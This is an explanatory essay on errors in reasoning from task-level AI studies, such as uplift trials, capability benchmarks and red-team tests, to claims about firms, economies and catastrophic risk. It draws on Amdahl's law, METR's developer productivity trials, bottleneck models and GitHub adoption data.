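# From Task-Level AI Studies to Claims About Firms, Economies and Catastrophic Risk: Errors in Moving Between Levels of Analysis

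## What task-level studies measure and what system-level claims assert

Much of what researchers know about the effects of artificial intelligence comes from task-level studies, which measure performance on individual tasks that the researchers set. An economist might give a chatbot to some office workers but not others, then time both groups on the same memo. A company might test its new model on several hundred programming problems and count the correct answers. Security staff might spend a week trying to persuade a model to explain how to make a nerve agent.

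People often cite such results to support claims about a firm's output, an economy's growth, the pace of AI research or the chance that somebody starts an epidemic. These are system-level claims, because each concerns a unit made of many interacting tasks, people or machines. Social scientists use the term "level of analysis" for the size of the unit a claim is about, and they were writing about the errors that come from changing the unit partway through an argument long before the first chatbot trials. A task result can suggest a larger effect than actually occurs in the firm or the economy, and it can also miss an effect that appears only in the larger unit.

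### Three kinds of study

In a randomised controlled trial (RCT), researchers randomly assign people, or sometimes tasks, to get AI or not. They then measure the human work, for example by minutes taken or a grader's mark. Since only chance separates the groups, the difference between their averages estimates the effect of AI. Many people in AI policy call these trials "human uplift studies", where uplift is the change in human performance caused by access to AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, call the name a misnomer because not every such trial finds that people do better with AI. They also point out that uplift is always relative to what the control group uses. Some control groups have internet search, while others have human experts or older software, and the same AI system can look impressive against one and unremarkable against another.

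A recent example is *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), an RCT with over 500 professionals in consulting, data analysis and management. Each additional year of progress in leading models was associated with an 8% reduction in the time participants took to finish a task. This is an average across the study's participants and tasks, so some participants may have gained nothing. It also doesn't measure how many hours a year a consultant spends on such tasks.

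In a capability evaluation, an AI system attempts a fixed set of tasks, and its score is usually the share it completes correctly. The evaluation involves no random assignment and often no human participants. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes these tests from impact evaluations, which measure what an AI system does once people are using it in the world. Regulators and developers nonetheless use capability scores to decide whether a system is safe to release, and firms use them to judge which tasks they could automate.

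Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) observe in *Harder Than the Task* that a benchmark task typically comes with a stated objective, information that is supplied or findable, and permission to act. Work inside an organisation seldom comes with all three. Their example is a human-resources employee who has to fix the official start date of some staff after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are spread across a handbook, a merger agreement, and the memories of a consultant and several former employees. Some of these sources conflict, and some are confidential. Of the 522 prominent benchmarks they examined, 118 (23%) claimed to cover any organisational difficulty of this kind. A high score on the rest is good evidence about how a model handles technical difficulty, but almost no evidence about whether it would handle the merger problem well or badly.

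In a red-team test, people or other AI models deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The usual result is an attack success rate, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of attacks judged to have drawn out undesirable behaviour. That fraction depends on which harmful requests the testers chose, the conditions they worked under and the judge, which may be a person, another model or a short program that searches replies for certain words. It is not the share of ordinary users who would get harmful help, because the testers did not sample the attacks from ordinary use. It is even further from the share of would-be attackers who would go on to hurt someone.

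### From a task to an economy, from a test item to the world

For economic claims, the levels are, from lowest to highest, the task, the worker, the firm and the economy. Drafting a report is a task, and a worker who drafts reports has many other duties. A firm combines workers with managers, equipment and customers, and in an economy firms buy from one another and compete. Political scientists similarly distinguish micro (individuals), meso (organisations) and macro (countries) levels. *L. Levels of Analysis* notes that analysts construct this ordering and that its boundaries vary by discipline.

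Claims about risk need a different set of levels. The lowest is the test item, such as one exam question about virology. The next is the attack step, such as growing a virus in a laboratory or gaining initial access to a company's network. The third is the attacker, a person or group who has to complete all the steps in order without getting caught. The highest is the world, which includes every attacker and defender over some period of time. Some questions concern an intermediate level, the deployed system, which is a model together with its filters, its monitoring and the staff who respond to alarms.

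### Fallacies of moving between levels

The fallacy of composition is inferring that a whole has a property because its parts have it. A spectator who stands up at a cricket match sees better, but if everyone stands, hardly anyone does. The fallacy of division is the same mistake in reverse, from the whole to its parts.

Some inferences from parts to wholes are valid. Fallacy Files, a reference site on logic, borrows the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "expansive" for properties that carry over from all the parts to the whole. Visibility is expansive because an object is visible if all its parts are, but invisibility is not, since tables are made of atoms too small to see. If AI halves the time needed for each draft in a fixed pile, it halves the time for the whole pile. Time savings of this narrow kind therefore add up, but an advantage over one's competitors does not.

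Statisticians describe two related errors in reasoning about associations between two quantities. The ecological fallacy is inferring an association among individuals from data on groups, and the atomistic fallacy is inferring an association among groups from data on individuals. Even if richer people die less often of heart disease, richer countries may have a higher death rate from it.

W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) is the classic demonstration that a correlation across groups can differ from the correlation across individuals. In the 1930 US census, about 9.9% of foreign-born people aged ten and over were illiterate, against 3.1% of the native-born. But states with larger shares of immigrants had lower illiteracy rates, because immigrants had tended to settle where the native population was more literate. For race, the correlation with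 illiteracy had the same sign among individuals and among states, but a different size.

| Unit that the correlation describes | Foreign birth and illiteracy | Being Black and illiteracy |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | +0.118 | +0.203 |
| States | −0.526 | +0.773 |
| Nine census divisions | −0.619 | +0.946 |

(In 2011 Manfred te Grotenhuis, Rob Eisinga and S. V. Subramanian found that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data for foreign birth, and put the state correlation at −0.46. The sign still flips.)

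The arithmetic behind the table is worth a moment. Rearranged slightly, Robinson's formula is

$$r = \eta_X\,\eta_Y\,r_e + \sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}\;r_w$$

Here $r$ is the correlation across all persons in the country, $r_e$ is the correlation across areas, and $r_w$ is the average correlation among persons within an area. The two $\eta$ terms run from 0 to 1 and measure how strongly each trait clusters by area. The person-level correlation combines a between-area part and a within-area part, which can have opposite signs. Nobody can learn $r_w$ from state percentages alone, or $r_e$ from studying people inside one area. Similarly, a trial inside a single firm provides good data on differences between people there but none on differences between firms.

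For decades many researchers took only half of this lesson. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* (2014) describes a resulting belief in epidemiology that associations among individuals are inherently more reliable than associations among groups. Subramanian, Nancy Krieger and colleagues reanalysed Robinson's census data and showed what that belief can hide. As Harvard Medical School recounts, they found higher illiteracy among both Black and white residents in states with legal segregation, with the larger effect on Black residents. A state's law is the same for everyone in the state, so comparing neighbours cannot reveal its effect. Many factors that determine the effect of AI are likewise shared by a whole group, such as a firm's approval rules or the price its rivals charge.

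The downward mistake also occurs in debates about AI. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI and the size of firms, cites findings that chatbots have barely changed aggregate earnings or hours and that only 3–7% of time savings reached workers' pay. These findings all predate the wide use of AI agents. It would be a fallacy of division to conclude from them that chatbots saved individual workers no time, and it would contradict the 3–7% figure, which is a share of savings that did occur.

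### Level errors and ordinary failures to generalise

A level error is easy to confuse with the more familiar problem of generalising from one group of people to another. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted to study AI in legal work but recruited law students, because practising lawyers cost too much. Whether the result holds for lawyers is a question about generalising, because the unit is still a person doing a legal task. Applying the result to a law firm's revenue or the price of legal advice changes the unit, and so raises a question about levels. *Randomised trials in context* (2015), a review of evidence in medicine and policy, describes the standard worry about trials as whether a treatment that worked for some participants will work for individuals in another population, which is a question about generalising because both groups are made up of individuals.

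Methodologists sort such problems by type of validity. Construct validity concerns whether the measures capture what the claim is about. Internal validity concerns whether AI caused the difference within the study, and external validity concerns whether the effect holds for other people, settings and outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also uses a fourth type, statistical conclusion validity, which covers problems such as samples too small to support the conclusion.

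An ordinary failure to generalise is a failure of external validity, but errors in moving between levels can involve other types of validity too. Paskov and colleagues identify an external validity problem when someone reads a task result as a forecast for a whole system, and a construct validity problem when someone treats a test of one route to an outcome as a measure of the outcome. Interference, where participants affect one another's results, threatens internal validity because the estimated effect may then be wrong even within the trial.

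These placements are reasonable, but the shared label of external validity obscures a practical difference. Repeating a study on other people can show whether its result holds for them, but not whether it holds for a larger unit such as a firm. Fifty more trials of report-writing in fifty more offices would still not measure any firm's output. A claim about the larger unit requires either measuring that unit directly or stating and defending an account of how its parts combine.

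For catastrophic risks, the first of those options is mostly unavailable. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, takes its tests of evidence from a 2025 framework by Salaudeen and colleagues. The framework also includes a test that the review does not apply, criterion validity, which means agreement with a standard already known to be sound. No such standard exists for a disaster that has never happened.

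### What practitioners report

The best evidence on how people read these studies in practice comes from the same interviews. In July and August 2025, Paskov and her co-authors, several of them at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, interviewed 16 experts who had run human uplift studies, out of 53 they approached. The interviews covered 16 distinct studies, all but one of them RCTs. Six dealt mainly with biology or biological risk, and seven tried in some way to estimate worst-case misuse by an attacker. The median study had 110 participants, the smallest had fewer than 20, and the largest had nearly 5,000.

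The interviewees said that others often treat uplift results as evidence about future, scaled-up or system-level effects, even when the researchers designed the study to estimate an effect at one moment under particular conditions. One expert distinguished two questions that people tend to confuse. Researchers ask "how good are people at using AIs for this task right now?", but decision-makers want to know how well people would do a few years after release, with much more practice. Another interviewee expected little uplift among complete novices, who do not yet know how to use the tool, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. In that case the trial would understate the later effect.

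A second finding concerns the many pathways for attacking a computer network or misusing a laboratory. A study can test only a few, so researchers pick one and constrain it. The expert warned that if participants with AI do no better on that pathway, the result doesn't rule out risk from the untested ones. Paskov and colleagues add that readers may still apply a result from one constrained pathway to the broader range of risks. That would make AI look safer than the evidence supports if the result is null, or more dangerous if the result is positive and the pathway was unusually easy.

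The evidence comes from interviews with sixteen people, who were found partly through one another's recommendations and only one of whom was at an AI company. These interviews are enough to establish that the misreadings occur and that the people closest to the studies worry about them. They include no count of how often policymakers make the mistake or how many decisions it has changed.

### One result carried upwards

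Suppose a trial shows that AI cuts the time to draft a report from four hours to two. Each step from that result to a claim about a larger unit, such as a firm or an economy, adds an assumption about how much the task contributes to that unit, what limits output after the task is done, how people react to each other, or who repeats the act and how often.

The task-level result holds without further assumptions for the writers and type of report in the trial, compared with the tools the control group had. Claiming that AI doubles a worker's output requires assuming that drafting fills the working week. If drafting takes eight hours of a forty-hour week, halving that time saves four hours, or a tenth of the week, and output rises only if the worker uses those hours productively. The trial may also understate the gain, because writers who draft faster might take on reports that previously weren't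 worth the effort. A trial that gives everyone the same fixed set of reports can't measure this.

Extending the result to the firm adds the assumption that no step after drafting delays the work. If one partner has to sign every report and can get through ten a week, doubling the number of drafts makes the queue longer. But the firm might reorganise by hiring a second reviewer or no longer reviewing routine reports, and it might then gain more than any single writer did.

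A claim about the economy also requires the assumption that the gain survives when every firm has the tool. A consultancy that delivers reports in half the time wins clients from slower rivals, but it loses that advantage once they catch up. Prices may then fall, in which case much of the benefit would go to customers and would not appear in the consultancy's accounts. The lower price might also attract people who had never bought reports before.

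Repetition matters most for rare events. Suppose AI puts a serious error into one draft in a thousand. A trial of median size, with 110 participants, has about 55 people in the AI group. If each writes one report, there is a 95% chance that the researchers see no such error. An economy that produces a million such drafts a day would produce about a thousand of these errors daily. It also matters who repeats the task. For office work, the average writer is a sensible guide to the total. If the task is a step towards a weapon, the average participant in a trial may be nearly irrelevant, because the harm depends on the few people who would attempt it, and researchers cannot recruit them.

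## From time saved on a task to a worker's output

The worker who spends a fifth of the week drafting reports, and halves that time with AI, gets through the whole job about 11% faster. The general rule is Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who worked out in 1967 how much a program gains when extra processors speed up only part of it. If a task takes a share $s$ of a worker's time and AI makes it $g$ times as fast, then

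$$\text{total speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/g}$$

With $s = 0.2$ and $g = 2$, this gives 1/0.9, or 1.11. If drafting took no time, the total speedup would be 1/0.8, or 1.25, so no drafting tool can make the week's work more than 25% faster. The total approaches this limit quickly as the tool gets faster. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper about AI in chip design, uses the same one-fifth share with a tool that is twenty times as fast, which gives a total speedup of 1.235.

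The actual share of working time that AI can help with is larger for programmers. *Academia x Industry* (2026) draws on a 2019 study of 5,928 software developers at Microsoft, who spent about 44% of their time on work that AI can now help with, such as coding, testing, documentation and code review. Making all of that work ten times as fast would speed up the whole job by a factor of 1.66.

The formula assumes that AI does nothing for the other 56% and that the developer keeps doing the same mix of work, and both assumptions can make its estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high for finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that gains in coding shrink at later stages of production.

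### Old tasks, new tasks and value

People rarely keep the same mix of work once part of it takes less time. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published three definitions of uplift that account for this change. Old tasks are the ones a person would do on a typical day without access to AI. New tasks are the ones the same person chooses with access to AI, whether or not they use AI for each one. Uplift on old tasks is the time those tasks take without AI divided by the time they take with it, and uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new tasks. Uplift in value is the value of the person's work with AI divided by its value without AI.

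METR gives the example of a software engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each a day. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents, and the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work. The original day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or +33%. With AI, the engineer produces four documents and eight pull requests a day. That work would have taken twelve hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or +50%.

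The uplift in value depends on how well extra pull requests make up for a shortage of documents. METR supposes, for illustration, that the day's value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. Value then rises 41%, from 4 to about 5.7.

In a more extreme version, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The worker used to finish four documents and four-fifths of a pull request in a day, and now finishes four of each. The three measures now differ widely.

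| Measure | Pull requests 2 times as fast | Pull requests 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | +33% | +67% |
| Uplift in value | +41% | +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | +50% | +200% |

All the figures in the right-hand column describe the same engineer on the same day. It is arithmetically correct to report either that AI has tripled this engineer's productivity or that it has raised it by two-thirds.

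Uplift on old tasks follows Amdahl's law, with $s$ as the share of time before AI. Uplift on new tasks follows Gustafson's law, $(1-p) + pg$, where $p$ is the task's share of time after AI. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) explains that Amdahl's law holds the mix of work fixed, while Gustafson's lets it change as the machine grows.

It is easy to apply one formula to numbers meant for the other. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) imagines a researcher who spends four hours coding with an AI agent, at four times the normal speed, and four hours in meetings, and puts the total uplift at 2.5. That is correct if four hours is the time spent coding with AI. If it is the time spent coding before AI, Amdahl's law applies and the uplift is 1.6. Amdahl's law is therefore the right formula for a time-use survey from 2019 but not for a log of last week's AI sessions, even if both show that coding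 takes half the day.

### Why value normally lies in between

Suppose uplift on old tasks is $a$. With AI, the engineer could do $a$ times as much of everything on the old list in the same eight hours. If $a$ times as much of everything is worth $a$ times as much, value rises by at least a factor of $a$, and by more if the engineer finds a better mix. Now suppose uplift on new tasks is $b$. Without AI, the engineer could have done $1/b$ of everything on the new list, but chose the old list. The old list must have been worth at least $1/b$ of the new one, so value rose by at most a factor of $b$.

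Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, write this as

$$\frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^0_j} \;\le\; \frac{u(x^1)}{u(x^0)} \;\le\; \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^1_j}$$

$t_j$ is the time task $j$ takes, $x_j$ is how much of it the person does, and $u$ is the value of the whole list. The superscript 0 means without AI and 1 means with it. Economists have used the same inequality since the 1920s to measure the cost of living. A price index based on last year's shopping overstates how much worse off people are, because it doesn't account for the fact that they can buy less of whatever became expensive.

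The argument holds only if the person chooses tasks to get the most value, knows how much AI helps with each one, and gets proportionally more value from doing proportionally more of everything. Any of these assumptions can fail. People spend time learning a new tool, giving up output now for the sake of output later. They also act on the speedup they think they are getting. METR accepts that such departures could reverse the order in practice, and in its own first trial, described below, experienced programmers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

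### Cadillac tasks

The gap between new-task uplift and value is widest for tasks that a person does only because AI has made them quick. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". Either Cunningham or Whitfill (they don't say which) began building personal apps once Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could produce a working one at the first attempt. Each app would once have taken months and now takes minutes, so the measured speedup is enormous. But the author had built almost no apps before, which suggests they weren't worth much compared with the months they would have taken. In such a case, uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by any factor.

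METR analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. The estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times the time the staff actually spent, depending on the person. Some of this work would not have been done without AI. In a check of eight pull requests, one staff member would not have done three and a half of them without AI, and these made up about 47% of that person's estimated no-AI time. In an Anthropic survey of its own employees, 27% of AI-assisted work was work that nobody would otherwise have done. METR treats the 1.5 to 13 range as a soft upper limit on how much more productive its staff became. It makes a related objection to Anthropic's economy-wide productivity estimate, which applies time savings on particular chatbot requests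 to much broader kinds of work.

Still, the fact that nobody did a task before AI shows only that it was worth less than the time it would have taken, so the task could still be valuable. Suppose a project would have taken 100 hours and was worth 90 hours of other work. It wasn't worth starting. If AI cuts the time to two hours, doing the project is a gain of 88 hours, and it may be the most valuable thing the worker does all year. Someone reading the transcripts couldn't tell this project from a frivolous app, because both appear as long jobs that became short.

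### METR's developer trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with the AI tools of February to June 2025, so its result is now historical. The 16 programmers worked on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed real jobs that needed doing, such as bug fixes, and each job was then randomly assigned to be done with AI allowed or not allowed. The 246 jobs averaged two hours each. Because the programmers made their lists before the assignment, they could not pick different work to suit the tool. That brings the result closer to uplift on old tasks, though the programmers drew up their lists in a world that already had AI.

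The jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The economists and machine-learning experts whom the researchers surveyed were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%. Screen recordings showed that, with AI allowed, the programmers wrote less code and searched less, but spent time prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking what it produced.

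Becker and colleagues found evidence that the programmers' deep familiarity with their projects and the projects' size, an average of 1.1 million lines of code, both contributed to the slowdown. They said the result was compatible with large speedups on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better AI might soon speed up the same programmers. The trial left out everything the programmers did besides programming. If tasks like those in the trial filled 44% of a week, as in the Microsoft data, a 19% slowdown on them would make the week's work take about 8% longer.

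The second trial began in August 2025, and METR soon found it hard to run. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that more and more programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The data that METR (2026) did collect cover 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
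|---|---|---|
| 10 developers from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero, so the figures, taken at face value, are compatible with a sizeable speedup or a small slowdown. METR considers them unreliable and thinks they probably understate the true speedup. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. The trial therefore lost the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this selection worse. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task had taken.

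Some of the problems could have the opposite effect. A few developers said they now attempted different kinds of tasks that suited AI agents, so the time saved might not bring an equal gain in value. METR still thinks, based on conversations with participants, that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

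The blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) roughly estimates the effect of the missing tasks and developers. It puts the speedup at 6% over the whole sample, and at 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which raised the estimate to 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a high estimate and doesn't present 20% as a best guess. It isn't an upper bound either, because nobody knows how much larger the speedup would have been on the withheld tasks than on the submitted ones.

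METR has since tried a design that never asks anyone to work without AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, participants were randomly assigned to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and all had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Because the task is fixed, participants can't withhold work or switch to something easier. But the pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure the uplift over working without AI, and one optimisation task is a small part of anybody's job.

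### The 19% figure as a verdict on AI

A *Fortune* article applied the first trial's result to much broader claims than the researchers intended. In *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*, Rogelberg (2026) wrote that the result contradicted grand predictions of how AI would change work and the economy, such as a forecast that it would raise US GDP by 15% by 2035. The article, first published in July 2025, also reported that the sample was small and specialised and that the researchers had avoided sweeping claims.

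The inference fails because it doesn't weight the trial's result by the share of work it covers. For a worker or an economy with many kinds of task, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of one over the sum of $s_i/g_i$, where $s_i$ is the share of time spent on each kind of task and $g_i$ is its speedup. The trial measured only one $g_i$, about 0.84, for experienced programmers working on code they knew well. Even on the generous assumption that such work takes up 1% of all working time, a 19% slowdown there would add only 0.19% to the total. The effect on GDP would depend almost entirely on the other 99%, about which the trial has no data. The forecast also concerns the tools of 2035, whereas the trial tested those of early 2025. The trial's result and the forecast could therefore both be correct. Treating the thirteenfold saving from METR's transcripts as a sign of coming growth would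 be the same mistake in the optimistic direction.

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, models how rapid adoption of AI could cause an economic crisis, and assumes that firms automate only some of the tasks they could, and only gradually. Chen justifies this partly by contrasting speedups of 14% to 56% in controlled experiments with METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down in realistic work. The assumption is plausible, but time per task is a poor guide to adoption. The programmers in METR's trial thought AI was helping them, and many of them kept using the AI code editor that METR had given them, despite the slowdown. Estimates of adoption have to come from data on what firms and workers actually use.

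### Asking about speed and value separately

As it becomes harder to run trials in which people work without AI, surveys look more attractive. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked one question about speed, which was how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. It also asked three questions about value, including how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

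The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed and, depending on the question, between 1.4 and 2 for value. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure, and was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. Its example is an academic who uses AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If this work takes up a tenth of the academic's working week, the speed measure is at least 0.9 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9, even if few people visit the website.

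The value answers are still opinions about a situation the respondents didn't observe. Programmers in the first trial misjudged the effect on their own time by about 40 percentage points, and value is harder to judge than time. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusual views on AI. METR's own staff, who know the earlier results, gave lower answers than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public work from two of them and concluded that both were overstating their gains. For future surveys inside AI companies, METR recommends asking managers the value question, since they may have a more realistic view of what an employee's extra output is worth.

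## Bottlenecks between faster steps and finished products

A worker's extra output becomes the firm's extra output only if the people who handle the work next can keep up, and how much this matters depends on how workers rely on each other's output. Barres and colleagues distinguish pooled, sequential and reciprocal interdependence. Three consultants who write separate reports do pooled work, and their time savings add up because none of them needs another's output. Work is sequential if one person's output is the next person's input, as when a partner signs off a consultant's report. In reciprocal work, the output goes back and forth, for example between an engineer and a reviewer who keeps asking for changes. Anyone who adds up the results of trials that time one person on one task is treating all work as pooled.

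### O-rings and weak links

The economist Michael Kremer modeled an extreme version of the problem in 1993. His O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, treats the quality of a finished good as the quality of every task multiplied together. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* applies the idea to single jobs, such as programming, where code that only partly works is useless.

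Suppose making a product takes ten tasks, each with a 95% chance of success, and any one mistake ruins the product. About 60% of the products will work. If AI then does five of the tasks perfectly, the figure rises to 77%, so nearly a quarter are still defective.

When the qualities of tasks multiply, the gain can also be larger than a test of the automated tasks would suggest. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines don't do. For example, a job might have four tasks, each with quality proportional to the hours spent on it. If a machine takes over two of them and does them exactly as well as the worker did, a capability test on those two would show no improvement. But the worker now has twice as long for each of the other two, so the quality of the whole goes up fourfold. The gain in practice would be smaller,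 because real work seldom gets twice as good in twice the time.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, makes a related argument about "weak links" in whole economies. How much a weak link limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. Demirer and colleagues explain that Jones's benchmark case sets σ at one half. Fully automating tasks that make up a share $s$ of spending then raises output by a factor of at most $1/(1-s)$. For a fifth of spending, the maximum gain is 25%, the same as Amdahl's law gives for a fifth of a worker's time.

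### How much of a gain reaches the next stage

Demirer and colleagues apply the weak-link argument to a single production process. In their model, software goes through six stages: lines of code, files, commits (saved bundles of related changes), pull requests, projects, and releases (packaged versions that users can install). Each stage after the first combines the output of the previous one with new effort, such as review or testing.

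Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by $A$, while effort at the next stage stays the same. Output at the next stage then rises by a factor of

$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the next stage responds to a small increase in what it receives. With $\theta$ = 0.5, 1% more code produces 0.5% more output. The elasticity $\sigma$ is between the incoming material and the effort at that stage, and $\rho$ is only a convenient way of rewriting it. (At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and its limiting value, $A^\theta$, applies instead.)

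Take a coding tool that raises output by 180%, so that $A$ = 2.8, and let $\theta$ be 0.5:

| σ | Gain at the next stage if A = 2.8 | Gain if A is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | no limit |
| 2 | 79% | no limit |

In the first row, ρ is −3. Raising 2.8 to that power gives about 0.046, the average of 0.046 and 1 is 0.523, and raising 0.523 to the power of −1/3 gives 1.24. A 180% gain in coding therefore becomes a 24% gain one stage later, a pass-through of about 13%. Even unlimited code would produce only a 26% gain, so better coding tools can add almost nothing more at that stage, however well they do on coding tests.

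Pass-through also shrinks as the gain in coding grows. With the same σ and $\theta$, a tool that raised coding by 10% would add 4.5% at the next stage, a pass-through of 45%. Anyone who measured pass-through with a weak tool and applied it to a strong one would greatly overestimate the strong tool's effect on the next stage.

A tool's gain shrinks less when the tool is used later in the process, because fewer stages follow. In the σ = 0.25 case, the 180% gain adds 24% to the finished product if it arises one stage before the end, but just under 10% if it arises two stages before. A 30% gain one stage before the end would add 11%. So a modest tool for reviewing code could add more to finished output than a tool for writing code whose gain in a task-level trial is six times as large.

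The formula assumes that effort at later stages doesn't change. If the engineers who save time on coding spend it on reviewing, more of the gain reaches the finished product than the formula predicts.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues tested the model on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and looked at three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take on a whole task and submit a pull request.

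These tools were not assigned at random, so the researchers used a matched event study. They paired each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer who had not, and compared how their output changed. They took the comparison developer's data from exactly one year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI in private. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

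| Stage | Autocomplete | Autocomplete, fitted model | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | starting value | +741% | +658% |
| Files | +51% | +54% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% | not measured |

The study's headline figures, summed over the three generations of tools, are increases of about 180% in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases. The figure for releases covers only autocomplete and interactive agents, because autonomous agents cannot publish a release themselves. Those two generations together raised commits by about 140%, which is still far more than they raised releases.

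The fitted column applies the formula stage by stage with σ = 0.25 and $\theta$ = 0.75, the values that best match the autocomplete data. An elasticity that low means extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at the later stages. With these values, even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10%. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so if the model is roughly right, the agents must also have helped directly with later stages. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the middle of the table, where interactive agents do much better than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code.

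The 0.25 is too uncertain to rely on heavily. The researchers chose two parameters to fit five numbers, assumed that both are the same at every stage, and call the model highly stylised. The release figures are also less certain than the commit figures. For interactive use, they range from 29% among people who adopted Claude Code to roughly zero among those who adopted GitHub's interactive agent or OpenAI's Codex, and the researchers can't tell whether the difference comes from the tools or from the people using them.

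Adopting a tool may also coincide with a burst of work that would have happened anyway. To check this, the researchers ran the same analysis on two non-AI products. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by an increase of about 23%, some of which Docker may have caused. Bursts of activity therefore don't explain most of the 109% increase for interactive agents.

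The headline figures are averages of each developer's percentage change, which isn't the same as the change in the group's total. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. The difference matters here because the least active developers gained most. Among the most active quarter of developers, the effects on commits were 21%, 62% and 7% for the three generations, or about half the headline total.

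Other features of the study could make it understate the effect on finished software. Most of the sample had published nothing in the eleven weeks before adopting the tool, and the release figures leave these developers out. The figures therefore miss anyone whose first release was possible only because of AI. The data cover only public projects, not internal company software, where review may be stricter or the need for new code greater.

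### More apps, no more use

Released software still needs to attract users. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software. New iPhone and iPad apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled between 2023 and mid-2026, and a long decline in new Google Play apps ended. The number of new programs on SourceForge changed little.

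The researchers report that total use of the new programs did not rise in any of the four marketplaces, although they had usage data for only three. They measured use by ratings or downloads in a program's first three months. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

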